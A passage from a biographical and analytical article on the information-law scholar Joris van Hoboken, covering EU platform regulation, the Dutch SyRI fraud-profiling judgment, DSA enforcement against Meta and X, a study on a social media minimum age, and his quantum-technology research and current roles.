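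European law is more permissive than this. In April 2022 the Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that in practice makes some large platforms check uploads in advance. The court found that the rule restricts free expression but has enough safeguards, including a ban on filters that do not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. Accuracy is therefore part of the legal test, and better software makes a filtering duty easier to defend in Europe.

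Like most companies that host content, Microsoft would not benefit from a duty to filter, so its interests as sponsor may be relevant to the 2020 paper. But van Hoboken had already examined in his thesis how liability pushes companies to remove lawful speech, and the paper also calls for measures that platforms tend to resist, such as sharing data with outside researchers.

### Ranking and the "neutral" recommender

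Llansó and colleagues want laws on ranking content to meet safeguards comparable to those for laws on removing it. A demoted post, like a demoted search result, can lose nearly all its readers without its writer knowing why. In 2019 Facebook began demoting anti-vaccination content, and YouTube reduced recommendations of "borderline" videos that broke none of its rules. If a government ordered such changes, it could suppress lawful speech without banning it. A government that told platforms what to promote would risk producing propaganda.

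They also reject the idea that a recommender can be neutral. A recommender system builds a profile of the user, compares it with each available item and ranks the items by how well they match. Somebody has to decide what a good match is. The available material is also skewed, because few people make videos explaining that the earth is round. Even a recommender that gave no view extra weight would therefore recommend too many videos from people who think it is flat.

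This makes several political proposals of the time hard to carry out. German broadcasting regulators wanted to forbid platforms from discriminating between journalistic sources, a Dutch state commission wanted a body to monitor diversity, and the American senator Josh Hawley wanted political balance. A diversity rule may require a platform to favour a small newspaper, which a non-discrimination rule would forbid.

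The evidence that recommendation algorithms radicalise people was also weaker than public debate suggested. Journalists at two Dutch news outlets collected data on 660,000 YouTube videos and 15 million recommendations. They found a closely connected network of right-wing channels, but their attempt to measure the algorithm's radicalising effect was inconclusive. Llansó and colleagues therefore warn against blaming algorithms alone for what users make, share and seek out.

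They prefer to give users more choice, such as several ways of ranking or a button that leads out of the usual selection. Harambam and van Hoboken had already tested reactions to such controls in news recommenders, in a 2019 study with other researchers. User choice keeps the government out of the ranking, but they concede that some people will use it to find more extremist material. Many others never touch the settings. These objections to ranking rules don't depend on the quality of the software, and someone would still have to choose the goal of a more capable recommender.

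### SyRI: profiling by the state

Van Hoboken's next work on automated decisions was *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021), which analysed SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. Naomi Appelman was a doctoral researcher at IViR and Ronan Ó Fathaigh a senior researcher there. The author note, unlike van Hoboken's in the AI paper, mentions Microsoft's support for the Brussels chair.

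A SyRI project began when several public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, proposed to examine a neighbourhood. If the minister agreed, they combined their records, which could include up to 17 types of data, including data on health, debts, education and work. Software replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. Officials checked the flagged cases and sent risk reports to the body concerned, which could start an investigation. The residents involved heard about it only then. The government used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, and according to *de Volkskrant* it never uncovered a case of fraud.

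A coalition of civil society organisations sued the state in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it lacked transparency and adequate safeguards. The government had kept the risk model secret even from the judges.

Appelman and colleagues regard the judgment as a landmark but criticise its reasoning. The court used principles from the GDPR, such as collecting no more data than necessary, to decide what the Convention required. The GDPR is EU law, while the Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with its own court. The judges could have applied the GDPR directly alongside the Convention. The three suspect that the judges chose the Convention because Dutch courts may not test statutes against the national constitution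 and are used to relying on human rights treaties. That choice also spared them a technical analysis of the GDPR, which expressly allows profiling to combat fraud where national law authorises it.

Their second criticism concerns the long argument in court over whether SyRI involved "big data", machine learning or automated decisions, which the judges could not settle without seeing the model. A crude checklist can set off the same investigation as an advanced model, so Appelman and colleagues doubt that more technical detail would have resolved the main issue, which is how a risk report affects the person it describes.

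Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum, 2021) considers it important but tied to the facts of the case, offering little guidance on fraud detection in general. Its practical effects were wider at first. The government decided not to appeal, and the Dutch employment agency began to review its own systems, as described in *The SyRI Victory*, published by the Digital Freedom Fund, a litigation fund on whose panel of experts van Hoboken sits. But ministers also pursued a new bill that would let public bodies and some private parties pool and analyse data. Appelman and colleagues thought it arguably more invasive than SyRI. The Dutch Senate passed the bill in 2024.

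## The Amsterdam professorship, the DSA Observatory and his present roles

Van Hoboken kept his position at IViR throughout his Brussels years. He had started there in 2006 as a doctoral researcher and later became a postdoctoral researcher, senior researcher and associate professor. According to IViR, he became full professor in the chair "Information Law, with special emphasis on Law and Digital Infrastructure" on 1 March 2024 and joined the managing board at the same time.

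IViR counts electronic communications, the internet, cloud computing and online platforms as digital infrastructure, along with technologies that may matter later, such as quantum technology. It created the chair because changes in the economy, democracy and social life now depend on these systems. A city that runs its parking permits on Amazon's servers, answers residents on WhatsApp and announces roadworks on Facebook relies on companies whose rules it did not help write. The chair also covers how infrastructure shapes law. For example, a parliament that bans children from social media needs the platforms to check users' ages.

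### Who directs the digital future

In a 2024 University of Amsterdam interview about the chair, van Hoboken said that Google, Microsoft and governments should not be the only ones with a say over technology that radically changes society. "Societies themselves should be able to direct their digital future," he said. He saw the EU's recent platform laws as a stronger counterforce to the companies. He added that lawyers and researchers often think about a technology's consequences early, but that this achieves little unless society, companies and politicians take it up.

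He was gloomier about law in general, which in his view "serves the interests of powerful parties particularly well". Such parties can pay for lawyers and lobbyists. Most people deal with a lawyer only when they have a problem, while companies use law strategically, for instance when deciding where to locate. He also said companies have a particularly strong influence on the technology rules that will apply to them. Governments also use law to keep their advantages, and his example was Western export rules meant to stop China from leading in quantum technology.

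If regulated companies shape their own rules, the EU's platform laws may suit them better than the laws' reputation suggests. Van Hoboken said that upholding rights takes constant effort, though he did not address this question directly. Much of his work since 2021 has been about what happens to platform laws after they are adopted.

### The DSA and its Observatory

The Digital Services Act kept the liability exemptions of 2000 and added duties that increase with a service's role and size. Every host must let people report illegal material and must give reasons when it removes a post. Online platforms, which also spread their users' posts to the public, must handle complaints and may not use deceptive design. The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or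 children. They must also undergo a yearly audit, offer a feed that does not use profiling and give researchers access to data. The European Commission is their main supervisor and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National regulators supervise smaller services.

The largest services had to comply with the Digital Services Act from August 2023 and the rest from 17 February 2024. Leiden Law Blog's *The Digital Services Act is here* complained that government delays had left the act without enforcement in the Netherlands.

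Van Hoboken's DSA Observatory started in January 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the law, so its researchers could comment while legislators were still negotiating the text. The Observatory lists its core team as van Hoboken, Ilaria Buri, Paddy Leerssen, Ronan Fahy, Natali Helberger, Martin Senftleben, João Pedro Quintais and Doris Buijs. Fahy also publishes as Ronan Ó Fathaigh, the name under which he co-wrote the SyRI article.

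The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, paid for the launch. DSA Observatory's *The DSA and Platform Regulation Conference* (2026) also lists as funders Civitates, a fund of European foundations, and the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, which finances a network with two German research institutes. The Dutch education ministry funds the wider programme of legal research to which the Observatory contributes. The list contains no technology company, unlike the funding of van Hoboken's Brussels chair. However, Civitates gave its grant under a programme called "Healthy Digital Public Sphere", and a funder with that aim probably thinks platforms need some regulation.

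After the act was final, Van Hoboken, Quintais and four others edited *Putting the Digital Services Act Into Practice* (2023), a collection of essays on enforcement, access to justice and the act's influence outside Europe. In it, Van Hoboken and Quintais ask whether the act can live up to its description as Europe's "Digital Constitution", and under what conditions.

The Observatory held its first large conference in February 2024, with nearly 200 participants and nearly 40 papers, as Jahangir (2026) recalls in *The Digital Services Act is a Lightning Rod for Debate*. The second, in February 2026, had 100 papers. Van Hoboken gave opening remarks and moderated the final panel, which included a Commission official, an Irish regulator and a lawyer in private practice. Two Commission officials also served on the programme committee. These contacts help researchers learn how enforcement works,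 but they also bring the Observatory close to an institution whose decisions it assesses.

Several of the Observatory's researchers told Jahangir what they had learned since 2024. John Albert said that many auditors found no coherent link between the risks platforms identified and the measures they took, yet still judged the platforms largely compliant. Leerssen said that American politicians had attacked the DSA as censorship in such exaggerated terms that people in Europe now hesitated to criticise it, for fear of legitimising those attacks.

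The European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million. According to EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), this was partly because X had deceived users by turning the blue check mark from a sign of verification into a paid feature. By the next day, X's owner, Elon Musk, was calling for the EU to be abolished. Van Hoboken discussed the fine and its politics on a Tech Policy Press podcast, Hendrix's *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk's X* (2025).

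### Taking a platform to court

A regulator can pursue only some violations and may come under political pressure. *Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), by Leerssen, Anna van Duin and van Hoboken, examines what private parties can achieve in court instead. Van Duin is a private law scholar at the University of Amsterdam. She and van Hoboken had worked on a 2020 study of a procedure for getting unlawful content removed quickly, written for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre.

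A claimant first has to show that a national court can apply the rule. Some rules of EU law have "direct effect", meaning they are clear and unconditional enough for a person to rely on them before a judge. If a rule lacks direct effect, the claimant can still argue that breaking the rule amounts to a tort or a breach of contract under national law. *Pathways to Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, an earlier report by the three and Iris Toepoel, assesses four provisions.

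| DSA provision | What the platform must do | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Respect users' fundamental rights when it moderates content | Among the clearest grounds for a direct claim |
| Article 25 | Avoid deceptive or manipulative design | Strong, but standing may be difficult and privacy and consumer law overlap with it |
| Article 35 | Reduce systemic risks | Weaker as a direct claim, but relevant to tort, contract and follow-on damages cases |
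| Article 40(12) | Give researchers access to public data | Strong, but the conditions researchers must meet are uncertain |

Article 35 is the hardest to use because it requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures but lets the platform choose among them, so a judge cannot easily say which measure the platform owed to a particular user.

Bits of Freedom, whose board van Hoboken had left in 2017, invoked Article 25 against Meta. Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed, but it was hard to find and the apps did not save a user's choice. In some cases, Instagram users on Android had to return to the profiled feed to reach their messages. Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order because the Netherlands was to hold an election on 29 October 2025.

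The court ruled on 2 October that the design was a prohibited "dark pattern", an interface that steers people away from a free choice. It gave Meta two weeks to let Dutch users keep the chronological feed as their default, with penalties of up to €5 million, as Jahangir (2025) reports in *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*. Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom told her that the urgent procedure took a week and a half, while a complaint to the regulators could take months. But the order applied only in the Netherlands, and if Bits of Freedom had lost, it could have had to pay Meta's lawyers as well as its own.

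Meta objected that such questions should be decided at EU level. This objection has some merit, since courts in 27 countries could interpret the same article differently. The DSA reduces this risk by forbidding national courts to contradict existing Commission decisions, but the Commission had not yet decided on Bits of Freedom's complaint.

Meta appealed, but it changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* reports that Meta then withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing. The appeal court upheld the order on 10 March, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). A small organisation had thus changed two very large platforms within months, which is a partial exception to van Hoboken's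 view of whom the law serves. But the appeal ruling gives other courts less guidance on Article 25 because Meta had stopped defending its design.

### A minimum age for social media

The Dutch coalition agreement of January 2026 calls for an enforceable European minimum age of 15 for social media "as long as social media are not sufficiently safe". The interior ministry funded a study of how to give this legal effect, and IViR published it on 18 June. In the study, *A Minimum Age for Social Media*, Leerssen and van Hoboken (2026) conclude that Europe has enough relevant law and that the priority should be to enforce it.

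A 14-year-old in Utrecht who wants a TikTok account is old enough under TikTok's terms, which, like those of most platforms, set a minimum age of 13. The DSA obliges these platforms to enforce their minimum age effectively and to provide a high level of safety for any minor on the service. In the Netherlands, the GDPR also requires a parent's consent until the age of 16. In practice the teenager will probably type in a date of birth, and nobody will contact the parents. Leerssen and van Hoboken write that large platforms and their users rarely, if ever, follow the existing age and consent rules.

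A new Dutch law could do less than the coalition agreement suggests. Because the EU has harmonised platform regulation, the Netherlands could forbid young people to use social media but could not order platforms to check ages. The Commission would still have to supervise the platforms. France has been working on a law of this type. An amendment to EU law would allow more, such as making it easier for the Commission to prove that an unsafe service needs a higher age limit.

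Every method of checking age has serious drawbacks. Children can lie about their date of birth. Software that estimates age from a face or from online behaviour mistakes some children for adults and some adults for children, and it may need intrusive data. Identity documents are more reliable, but adults must prove their age too, and people without suitable documents may lose access. Teenagers can get around the checks with an adult's help or a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Leerssen and van Hoboken therefore consider compulsory verification for all users disproportionate.

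They use Australia as a test case. It introduced a minimum age of 16 for social media in December 2025, and figures from the law's first months suggested that about 63% of 14- and 15-year-olds were still using it. Parents or the young people themselves had closed more than half of the deactivated accounts. Compliance could rise if a new generation grows up without accounts.

Leerssen and van Hoboken see merit in a tiered limit, with no access under 13 and a safer version of the service from 13 to 15. A total ban may discourage platforms from making their services safer for children, since officially no children would be using them. They accept that the evidence of harm from social media is disputed, but say a government may still act as a precaution.

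Their advice to put enforcement first has a weak point, which they partly acknowledge. The Dutch government cannot direct the Commission or the independent regulators, so it could do little beyond informing and supporting parents. Enforcing a limit of 13 also requires platforms to find out which users are under 13, which brings back many of the same privacy problems. Still, they were sceptical of the government's plan even though the ministry paid for the study.

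### Quantum technology, the cloud and AI

Van Hoboken leads a research group on the law and governance of quantum technologies. This work grew out of his interest in encryption, and in November 2019 he chaired a workshop in Amsterdam on what quantum computing means for encryption policy. Much current encryption relies on calculations that ordinary computers take far too long to do, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. A powerful enough quantum computer could do them quickly. A spy agency can copy encrypted medical files today and wait for such a machine to decrypt them, so hospitals and governments need new encryption methods well before it exists.

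In the 2024 interview he also mentioned quantum sensors that might one day see through walls, and asked who should have access to quantum computers. His recent articles focus on the politics of quantum technology. With Plixavra Vogiatzoglou he wrote about what the EU wants to achieve with "digital sovereignty" in this field, and with Petros Terzis and Niels ten Oever about the geopolitical worries behind technical standards. Standards matter because companies whose methods become the norm gain an advantage over those that have to adapt. A 2023 article with Ot van Daalen and M. Rucz examined EU export rules for surveillance equipment and the difficulty of applying human rights reasoning to them.

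The Dutch science foundation and Quantum Delta NL, the national quantum programme, fund the group. Quantum Delta NL exists to build up the Dutch quantum sector, so it is paying for research into the risks of a technology it promotes. Van Hoboken helps manage the programme's work on legal, ethical and social questions.

Van Hoboken returned to cloud computing in "The Many Shades of Clouds" (2026), an article with Terzis and A. Mittal. Its subtitle is a complaint that law "fails (us) in seeing power in the digital economy". EU platform law gives some grounds for this. Under the DSA, a company that only rents out storage has far fewer duties than a social network, even if thousands of other businesses depend on it. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, can cover cloud services, but the Commission's first list under it, in 2023, included none.

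In 2025, Fahy, Buijs and van Hoboken published an article on how the DSA regulates disinformation, much of which is lawful. Fahy and van Hoboken also worked with other colleagues on reports about election disinformation on Wikipedia and other community-governed sites. The DSA suits such sites poorly because it places duties on the company or foundation behind a site, while volunteers make most decisions about Wikipedia's content.

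Van Hoboken has said little in public about the EU's AI Act or generative AI. In the 2024 interview he said only that people sometimes say society has missed its chance to shape AI, although researchers were already discussing its possible effects in the 1960s. A 2021 chapter with Svetlana Yakovleva on AI, data protection and trade predates ChatGPT and the adoption of the AI Act. In May 2026 he chaired a panel in Brussels on digital sovereignty that covered AI and quantum technology.

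### Colleagues, doctoral students and present roles

Natali Helberger has published with van Hoboken since 2008, including on how to give readers a say in news recommenders. Since 2019 the two have led a law school research initiative on digital decision-making with Mireille van Eechoud, who is now dean. Leerssen co-wrote the 2020 paper on AI and content moderation and has since organised IViR's summer course on platform regulation with van Hoboken.

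Van Hoboken's University of Amsterdam profile lists two doctoral theses by other scholars, which suggests that he supervised them, but the profile does not specify his role. Van Daalen's *Making and breaking with science and conscience* (2022) examines whether the governance of information security is compatible with human rights, in the context of quantum computing and encryption. Naomi Appelman's *Contesting online exclusion* (2025) studies EU rules on content moderation using agonism, a political theory that treats conflict as a permanent and legitimate part of democracy.

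Some of his outside roles overlap with his research. In October and November 2026 he and Leerssen were consultants for a DSA training course at the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the main Dutch regulator for the act. The University of Amsterdam profile gives these current posts and interests:

- **At IViR:** full professor, member of the board of directors and management team, and founding director of the DSA Observatory.
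- **Research programmes:** co-leader of the law school's Democratic Digital Transformation initiative (2026–2031), principal investigator in REGULAIRE, a European training network for researchers, and contributor to AlgoSoc.
- **Quantum technology:** head of the research group, member of the Quantum Delta NL management team for legal, ethical and social aspects, chair of the legal and societal advisory board of the Quantum Software Consortium, and member of an OECD expert group.
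- **Civil society:** member of the advisory board of CDT Europe, the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (since 2025), member of the Digital Freedom Fund's panel of experts, and observer at European Digital Rights.
- **Other outside work:** independent researcher and adviser through R&P V.o.f., a firm of which he is an owner, and guest lecturer in an MBA programme at Nyenrode, a Dutch business university.
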